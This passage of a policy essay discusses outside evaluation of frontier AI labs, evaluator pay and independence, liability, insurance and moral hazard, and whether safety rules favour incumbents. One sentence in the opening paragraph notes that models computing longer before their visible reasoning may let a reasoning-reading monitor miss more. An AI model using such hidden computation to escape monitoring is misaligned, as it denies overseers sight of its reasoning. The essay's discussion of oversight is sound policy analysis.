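The labs have still kept back some of the most relevant information. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, the internal designs of its models. The company cited a high risk of leaks, according to The Wall Street Journal. Architectures were also central to the dispute at OpenAI, where the three fired researchers had warned that new ones could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI recently changed its models so they can compute for longer before writing each token of their visible reasoning.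 An evaluator who can't study such a change may find it hard to judge how much a monitor that reads the reasoning will miss. METR also said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share from an earlier pilot project.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He also thinks pay would be a problem, because he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the lab employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the lab. If they earn similar salaries from funders who are invested in Anthropic, he considers them hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor Arthur Andersen.

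His comparison may be too harsh on METR, whose reports Anthropic can't block. It fits Accenture better, because Anthropic pays that firm directly. Pay is a problem in either case. Celia Ford, writing in the same newsletter as Hashim, notes that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. She worries that outside experts will soften their criticism if they merely think they have a good chance of being hired.

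A law could deal with much of this by guaranteeing evaluators access, paying them from a levy on all frontier labs, and making them wait before they join a lab they have inspected. The levy could be small, since a hundred evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in half a day. In *ModelTalk*, Schneider, Lambert and Sun also discuss METR's near-monopoly on trust and doubt that such arrangements will survive without legislation. A single quarrel between METR and a lab could end that lab's most credible outside scrutiny.

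### Liability and insurance

Liability covers deployment almost automatically, because a court looks at how the harm came about. Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. A lab that left a dangerous test connected to the internet would have a weak defence, particularly if several labs were already known to have made the same mistake, because each disclosed incident makes it easier to show that a careful company would have checked. But victims have to find out who harmed them. The Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system, and Google didn't disclose its cases until a newspaper asked.

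Amodei and thezvi think liability is necessary but insufficient, partly because a catastrophe could cost more than any lab owns. Insurance can help by making a lab pay for risk before an accident. Suppose a policy covers $20 billion of damage and the chance of a claim is 1% a year, so a fair premium is $200 million a year. If better isolation and faster alerts would halve that chance, an insurer who can verify them can lower the premium to $100 million, so the lab gains if they cost less than the $100 million a year it saves. If the insurer can't verify them, the premium stays the same and the lab has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

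Trout examines which of these effects is stronger. Insurers can counter moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the lab, monitoring it, refusing to cover labs that don't follow a safety code, and funding safety research. In other industries, they have also failed by underpricing policies to win business, or by encouraging clients to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help least with accidents that harm a product's buyers, so it is better suited to covering attacks by agents on strangers than agents' annoying behaviour towards customers.

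The main obstacle to insuring labs is setting a price, because insurers normally estimate risk from many past claims and there is no record of catastrophic AI accidents. Near misses could partly fill the gap if labs had to report them in a common format, including how long each one went unnoticed. Insurers would then have a commercial reason to ask for the information about monitoring and response that buyers rarely see.

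### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Critics on opposite sides suspect that Anthropic is asking for rules that suit it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concludes that Anthropic's leaders are sincere and calls the accusation convenient for those who want faster development. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* dismisses pacing as unrealistic and aimed mostly at political control of AI. Karpf wants stronger government than Sacks does but shares his suspicion. He argues that Amodei's proposals would require the whole industry to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. He would prefer that regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law aggressively and that the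 industry not write it.

Even a sincere executive can favour rules that cost rivals more. The costs depend on the type of rule. A $20 million audit takes 4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 0.03% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. Some bills therefore apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them, and a small company might well have to meet the same standards if its large customers or suppliers demand it.

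The suspicion is much less plausible for a waiting period. A rule that kept a lab from using its newest model for research for 60 to 90 days would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leaders most and give smaller competitors time to catch up. A common limit on how fast all labs may improve, by contrast, could freeze the current ranking with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top.
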